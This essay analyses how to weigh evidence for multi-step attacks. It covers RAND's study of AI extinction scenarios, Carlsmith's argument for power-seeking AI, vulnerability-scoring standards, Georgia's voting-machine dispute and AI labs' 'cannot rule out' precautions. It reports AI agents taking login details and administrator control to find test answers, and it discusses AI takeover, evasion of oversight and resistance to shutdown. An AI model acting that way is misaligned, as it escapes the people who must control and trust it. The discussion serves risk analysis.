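
The research organisation RAND used the narrower outcome in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team counted only the death of every human being. They asked whether AI could cause this, leaving aside whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tested it against three dangers that people commonly regard as existential.

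| Danger | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and widely spread |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Not through ordinary warming, but possibly through deliberate warming on an industrial scale | The AI would have to evade international monitoring |

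Human extinction is an extremely demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

In every scenario, the AI would also have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these four requirements were not met. But the team thought somebody could plausibly build an AI that met them all, perhaps by accident, and could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate warming.

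Vermeer describes the work as an analysis of what each scenario would require. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) described it as three simulations, which makes it sound closer to a demonstration than it was. The team did not estimate the probability of any of the four requirements, and doubted that such forecasts are much use for policy.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND put the steps in the wrong order, because conquerors rarely kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The group also sees no reason why a highly capable AI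 would limit itself to the three dangers RAND examined.

The reply is right that RAND's result is little evidence about loss of control, and Carlsmith's fifth premise could be true even if all of RAND's scenarios failed. But the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and the AI has no obvious equivalent. The group suggests hacking, bribery and propaganda, but admits that this is speculative. It has replaced a hard final step with an easier one, but this moves much of the difficulty to the earlier step of taking control, for which the group has no better evidence than RAND had.

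### Which premises have moved

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts the evidence by the steps of the power-seeking argument. Newer findings, sorted the same way, bear mostly on the early steps.

The evidence on the first premise has changed the most. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and cited how often they still made things up. That argument is now out of date, because by late 2026 AI agents had planned and carried out intrusions lasting several days, including one against a real company. Wallace's 10% estimate that the technology would arrive by 2070 now looks much too low, although people can still dispute whether any current system has the strategic awareness in Carlsmith's definition.

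The second premise has become more likely too. Carlsmith's main doubt was that companies might get most of what they wanted from specialised tools that don't plan, but companies now sell general agents such as Claude Code.

If these two premises were certain and the later figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's original total would roughly double. But the later figures may change, because his 40% for difficult alignment allowed for up to 50 years of research, and systems that arrive early leave less time for it. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if the technology came after 2070. Evidence of early arrival can therefore raise the probability of the third premise, even if it provides no new information about alignment itself.

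Evidence about behaviour is more mixed. The agents at Hugging Face collected login details and gained administrator control to find test answers. This supports Thorstad's middle version of instrumental convergence, that AI systems will sometimes pursue power because it is useful. It gives much less support to the strongest version, because the agents sought access to one company's files and showed no sign of pursuing anything larger. Carlsmith's fourth premise also concerns systems in ordinary use and a trillion dollars of damage, whereas these were research systems with reduced safeguards, and the known harm was a tiny fraction of that amount.

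How people respond to such incidents also matters, because Carlsmith expected early accidents to bring corrections, while Soares expected people to waste the warning. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that several executives have endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. This is slightly more encouraging than Soares's prediction. But an endorsement requires little sacrifice, and a slowdown that lost the companies customers would be much better evidence.

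On the fifth premise, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence of progress in planning and gaining access. It is weaker evidence of progress in resisting shutdown, since the company removed the agents within days. Progress in hacking may also be weak evidence of progress toward RAND's requirement for control of physical systems, because AI gave novices no clear advantage in completing a laboratory workflow.

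Most of these findings come from different models in different conditions, so combining them would repeat the mistake of joining steps from a dozen papers. No single system has shown all the abilities together, let alone the goals. Testers can safely examine some of the links between steps. For example, they can give a capable planner a long task in a simulation, leave it useful but forbidden access, and measure how often it takes the access and how far it goes. They could then compare planners to see whether better ones behave better or worse, which would help show how the third premise depends on the first.

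The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is much harder to test. Whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent loss of control depends on what governments, companies and the public did in the weeks afterwards, and a simulation would have to assume most of that. Most of the available evidence comes from comparisons with Covid and nuclear accidents, from which Soares and Carlsmith drew opposite lessons.

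## How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it?

People usually have to decide whether to take a precaution before anyone knows whether the attack would work. Carlsmith and Soares may never agree about AI catastrophe, but governments still have to choose how much to spend on preventing one. How much evidence they need depends on how much the precaution costs and how much harm it could prevent.

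### The cost threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the attack has a probability of p. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L, so the precaution pays when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

A $1 million precaution against a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above one in 1,000. If the precaution would stop only a quarter of attacks, the threshold rises to one in 250. The precaution's cost includes side effects, such as the slower memory that AMD's customers got with their protection against Rowhammer.

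Much of the argument about an attack chain may not affect the decision. The attack with five steps at 80% each had a 33% chance of success if the steps were independent, and 54% if half of the attackers were experts. If somebody is sure to try it, both figures are far above the threshold of one in 1,000, so the owner should spend the $1 million without finding out which is right. If the precaution cost $400 million, the threshold would be 40%, which falls between the two figures, and the owner would need to know which is right.

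Estimates can also fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an attack at one in 100 and another at one in 100,000. An owner who finds them equally believable should use the average, about one in 200, and buy the $1 million precaution. If the owner gives the first expert only a 10% chance of being right, the weighted average is still about one in 1,000. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) reach a similar view of biological research in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, writing that uncertainty about a hazard is "usually a cause for caution rather than reassurance" because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it.

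We can use the same numbers to calculate what better evidence is worth. Without a test, the owner spends $1 million. With a test that reveals which expert is right, the owner spends $1 million half the time, and otherwise skips the precaution and accepts an expected loss of $10,000. That averages $505,000, so the test is worth up to $495,000. If both experts' estimates had been above one in 1,000, the test would be worth nothing for this decision, because the owner would take the precaution either way.

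The rule works badly when the loss is enormous. A $1 million precaution against a $1 trillion loss is worth its cost if the chance of that loss is above one in a million. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance by thinking about the steps, as the dispute over Mueller's twenty barriers showed. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any precaution. People can describe such disasters faster than anyone can pay to prevent them, so the owner still has to decide which chains to spend money guarding against.

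### What existing standards count as proof

A company with thousands of unfixed software flaws can't do this calculation for each one, so many companies rely on shared standards. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains one of these, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 includes a value called exploit maturity. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* lists the options as attacked, proof of concept, unreported and not defined.

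If nobody records whether attacks or a public proof of concept exist, CVSS uses the worst case, as FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains. The score falls if somebody confirms that there are no known attacks and no public proof of concept, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that this is the responsibility of the organisation that has the flaw. Defenders must therefore supply the evidence that lowers the score. A search that finds nothing is enough, although such a search would have missed the Flame malware before 2012.

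CISA takes the opposite approach in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Before a flaw is listed, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, or tried to, against a system without the owner's permission. The flaw must also have an official identification number and a clear remedy, such as an update. A public proof of concept doesn't count as evidence, but a failed attack does, even one against a honeypot (a decoy computer set up to attract intruders). A listing therefore shows that someone has tried to use the flaw, but not always that they succeeded.

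CISA's *BOD 22-01* requires federal agencies to fix the flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It is reasonable to require strong evidence for an order that makes many organisations drop other work. But a flaw can be listed only after someone has used it in an attack, and CISA may not learn of the attack until much later.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also manages, uses data on past attacks to estimate the chance that somebody will try to exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. A company could use this figure in the cost calculation, but only after adjusting it, because EPSS covers attempts anywhere in the world rather than against that company specifically.

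The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. The public version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the NRC keeps the details secret. Plant operators can't avoid this requirement by arguing that no such group exists, and mock attackers regularly test their guards.

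The main dispute is over how strong an attacking force nuclear plants should have to defend against. After the September 11 attacks, campaigners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assume a force as large as the group of 19 hijackers and to require protection against aircraft. The NRC left aircraft out of its 2007 rule, arguing that other parts of government were responsible for stopping them, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had warned in 2006 that the way the NRC consulted the industry gave companies an opportunity to influence its threat assessment.

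Part of the trouble is that the NRC asks what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. That combines the attackers' strength with the cost of stopping them, even though a power company's budget for guards doesn't change how strong the attackers are. The cost threshold treats the two separately.

| Standard | What it accepts as evidence | How it treats chains |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS exploit maturity | Known attacks or public exploit code | Rates one flaw at a time |
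| CISA's catalogue | A real attempt, even a failed one | Lists each flaw separately |
| EPSS | Patterns in past attacks | Forecasts one flaw at a time |
| Design basis threat | None needed that such attackers exist; mock attacks test the defences | Tests the attack from arrival at the plant |

The three software standards can mislead anyone who uses them to judge a chain. Suppose EPSS gives each of three flaws a 40% chance of being exploited. Multiplying the figures gives 6.4%, but if criminals always use the three together, as the Coruna kit did with its iPhone exploits, the chance that they use all three is 40%. CVSS scores can also mislead, because a flaw with a low score may connect two serious ones. FIRST's guidance for CVSS 3.1 lets analysts score a combination of flaws, but they have to establish for themselves that one flaw leads to the next.

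The design basis threat comes closest to an assessment of a whole attack, but it assumes that somebody has recruited, trained and armed the attackers without the police noticing. Mueller thinks these steps would usually fail.

### Georgia's voting machines

In the US state of Georgia, people who vote in person choose candidates on a touchscreen made by Dominion Voting Systems. The machine prints a ballot with their choices in words and in a QR code. Scanners count only the code, which voters can't read. A group of voters sued the state in 2017 over an older system and continued the case against this one. In September 2020 the court let their experts test a machine.

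Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University found flaws in voting equipment in about 12 person-weeks and developed several proofs of concept for changing votes (Halderman 2023). The most serious flaw could let someone who controlled a county's central election computer affect every touchscreen in the county. Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes in a past election.

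Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE, the organisation behind ATT&CK, to review the findings. According to MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022), its team had no access to the machines or the proofs of concept, so it assumed that the technical steps worked and asked whether anyone could use them to change the outcome of a Georgia election. The team rated six attacks for difficulty, time, scale and the chance of detection, and judged all of them "operationally infeasible". Five would affect only one machine at a time. The sixth, through the central computer, could affect many, but MITRE concluded that the state's access controls would prevent it.

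According to a footnote, this conclusion assumes "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. In an appendix, MITRE lists the controls it assumed, which it adapted from CISA's recommendations of a month earlier, and matches them with Georgia's laws, rules and procedures. But the existence of a rule is weak evidence that officials follow it. Halderman quotes a 2021 memo from the election director of Coffee County, who found that the county had kept its equipment in a room with an unlocked outside door. Local officials had also given outsiders repeated access to voting equipment, and copies of the state's voting software had spread widely.

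Halderman called MITRE's assumption ridiculous, and in June 2023 more than 25 experts asked MITRE to retract its report. They had a strong case. Georgia has 159 counties, and if each independently had a 99% chance of keeping its equipment secure, the chance that all of them did would be only 20%. MITRE had in effect made a composition argument for safety, inferring that the whole system works because each control does.

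To change a statewide result, an attacker with access to one county's equipment would still need a working attack, a close race and a way to avoid detection. MITRE pointed out that an audit of the printed words would reveal any attack that changed only the codes. But according to Halderman's earlier report, Georgia required such an audit for only one contest every two years. The state did count every ballot by hand in the 2020 presidential race, which is good evidence that nobody changed that result through the codes alone. If an attack changed the words as well, only voters could notice, and MITRE said it had too little information to judge whether that would work.

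CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) confirmed nine flaws and advised election officials to reduce the risks "as soon as possible". It also reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election, and noted that an attacker would need access to the machines, the central system or the files that go onto the machines. These statements are consistent because they apply to different decisions. Confirming that the flaws are real is enough to justify a cheap update, but replacing the whole voting system requires evidence that an attacker could also get past the other safeguards. Doubting a past result requires evidence of an actual attack, and neither side in this dispute had any. Even so, ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting system* reports that people trying to support Donald Trump's claims of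 a stolen election seized on Halderman's findings.

The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. In a statement that AllOnGeorgia published, Dominion argued that a security assessment should cover procedures such as audits and access controls as well as the technology. That is a fair requirement for a claim about election outcomes, but Halderman could not lawfully test those procedures by attacking a real election. Greenhalgh and Stark, consultants to the voters who had sued, replied that the state's experts had had his report since July 2021 and, to their knowledge, had never tried to replicate or refute it. Dominion was better placed than anyone to arrange a test, but the review it commissioned did not include one.

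The court instead required the voters to show a legal injury. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Amy Totenberg dismissed the case after a 17-day trial because they had not shown one, and being unable to read the code did not count. She wrote that their work had identified "substantial concerns" about the system's security, but she had no power to decide whether they were right, so seven years of litigation left the credibility of the attack unsettled.

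Dominion produced an update, which federal officials certified in March 2023, but Georgia decided not to install it on the roughly 33,000 machines it had bought until after the 2024 election. According to Halderman, a hurried update in October 2020 had made the machines easier to attack. Georgia therefore had reason to test the new update carefully, but that hardly justified waiting 18 months.

In June 2026, state lawmakers put off a ban on the QR codes until 2028, according to ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026). WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026) reports that on 1 October a divided state election board voted to update the software, partly because of concerns about security patches. That vote came more than five years after Halderman filed his report.

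### "Cannot rule out"

Some AI companies have adopted precautions before anyone proved they were necessary. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards under its own policy, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models.

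OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking on 7 August 2026. After a few days of tests, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing.

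A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra qualified. In expert-led tests, the model had escaped a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and had gone from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

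These chains are complete for an attacker who wants to control one computer, and they are much better evidence than separate flaws would be. But they cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the first condition requires many systems, and neither is an attack on a whole organisation. OpenAI based its conclusion on all its evidence, including benchmarks. It may well be right, but outsiders can't check how it got from these examples to "many".

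The best argument for acting on "cannot rule out" is that ruling something out takes a great deal of testing. If a model fails at an attack ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. That result would apply only to the tools and instructions they used, and a more skilled user might do better.

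OpenAI took 25 days to gather the evidence for its rating. If it had waited for that evidence before tightening controls, Astra would have spent those days under weaker ones. Acting early was safer because a company can relax an unnecessary precaution later but can't get back a stolen model. The precautions had real but limited drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

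The argument against requiring a company to rule out danger is that almost nobody can ever rule anything out. Herley's objection to security claims applies here, since no observation can prove that a model is safe. A company with poor tests can rule out little and so should take more precautions, but it can just as easily notice nothing and take none. The company also sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. If it announces that its model may be dangerously capable, it is advertising the model too.

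A precaution like Anthropic's is hard to evaluate afterwards. The virology trial included Claude Opus 4, but its results were too uncertain to show whether the safeguards were necessary. A lack of attacks wouldn't show this either, because it could mean that the safeguards worked or that they weren't needed.

OpenAI's use of the "cannot rule out" standard is easier to defend because the company had published its threshold beforehand and reported a verdict within a month. The standard is a reasonable basis for a temporary precaution while testing continues. But if nobody says which results would end the precaution, the claim behind it becomes as hard to refute as a warning with no deadline.

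### When a demonstration does harm

A sceptic can reasonably want to see the whole attack before paying for an expensive precaution. But demonstrating even one step can help attackers. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing a piece is more hazardous when few others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because it saves an attacker the most work. That piece is usually also the one sceptics most want to see.

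The danger of publishing depends on who might use the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled groups, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because they probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery may help some of them past an obstacle that would have stopped them. An analyst therefore has to decide which of Sandberg and Nelson's actors to worry about before choosing what to publish.

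In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Some experts thought the researchers should never have published the work. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. It is plausible that publication both raised the risk of misuse and encouraged work on drugs, but nobody has measured either effect.

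Warning about an attack can do harm even if no one has demonstrated it. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because American officials had expressed concern about bioterrorism.

Software differs from biology because a manufacturer can often fix a flaw once it knows about it. In Princeton CITP's *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023), a group of security experts argued that keeping a flaw secret after the manufacturer has had time to fix it harms users. The Georgia case complicates this argument because the state had not installed the available fix, so publication informed both attackers and voters. The court released the report in June 2023 with a few technical details removed, at the request of both sides.

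### Substitutes for a full demonstration

Independent replication can show whether a disputed step is real. In 2014, two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment and made it harder to correct what turned out to be a false alarm. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

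Replication usually covers one step of an attack chain. CISA confirmed the flaws in Georgia's machines, but this did not establish whether an attacker could reach the machines and avoid detection.

Researchers can sometimes test one doubtful link in an attack chain on its own. MITRE had suggested that voters might notice if a machine printed the wrong choices. Halderman and his students had already held a mock election in which they secretly changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 6% of participants reported it. People may take less care in a mock election, but real voters don't seem much more careful. University of Georgia researchers watched voters in November 2020 and found that 51% barely glanced at their ballots, even after poll workers had prompted them to check. The two studies make it much more believable that voters would miss a changed vote, but they don't show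 whether an attacker could get a machine to print one.

Stating assumptions takes less work than testing them and can be nearly as useful. Because MITRE stated that it assumed effective access controls, its critics knew exactly which evidence would count against its report, and they had such evidence. But a list of assumptions helps only people who read it. In *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), Georgia's Secretary of State, the state's top election official, announced that the report "confirms that Georgia's election infrastructure is secured by the toughest safeguards", although MITRE had only assumed those safeguards.

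Experts can also record predictions before a test. They did this for the virology trial, and their forecast for the AI group proved far too high. Without that record, some of them might have remembered expecting a low figure. Comparing forecasts with results shows how far to trust similar experts about similar steps, but this can't be done for the whole attack if nobody will ever run it.

Confidential review lets someone check dangerous details without publishing them. Halderman's report went under seal on 1 July 2021. The court had the parties share it with Dominion that December and let Halderman share it with CISA in February 2022. CISA published its advisory that June, so other states with the same machines waited 11 months for a public warning. Even then, the advisory contained too little detail for their officials to see why the fixes mattered. Outsiders also have to trust the reviewer,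 as they had to trust Boeing and the FAA about the 787.

Regulators can ask for evidence before a product goes on sale, when a demonstration is safest. Federally accredited laboratories had repeatedly tested Georgia's machines before Halderman found flaws in them, and he reports that the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) later said those flaws did not violate its requirements. EAC (2022) announced that certification under its new guidelines would include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. This requires the manufacturer's product to withstand an attack before any voter uses it, instead of leaving voters to find an expert and go to court. But laboratories test only the machine, so they would not have found the unlocked door in Coffee County.
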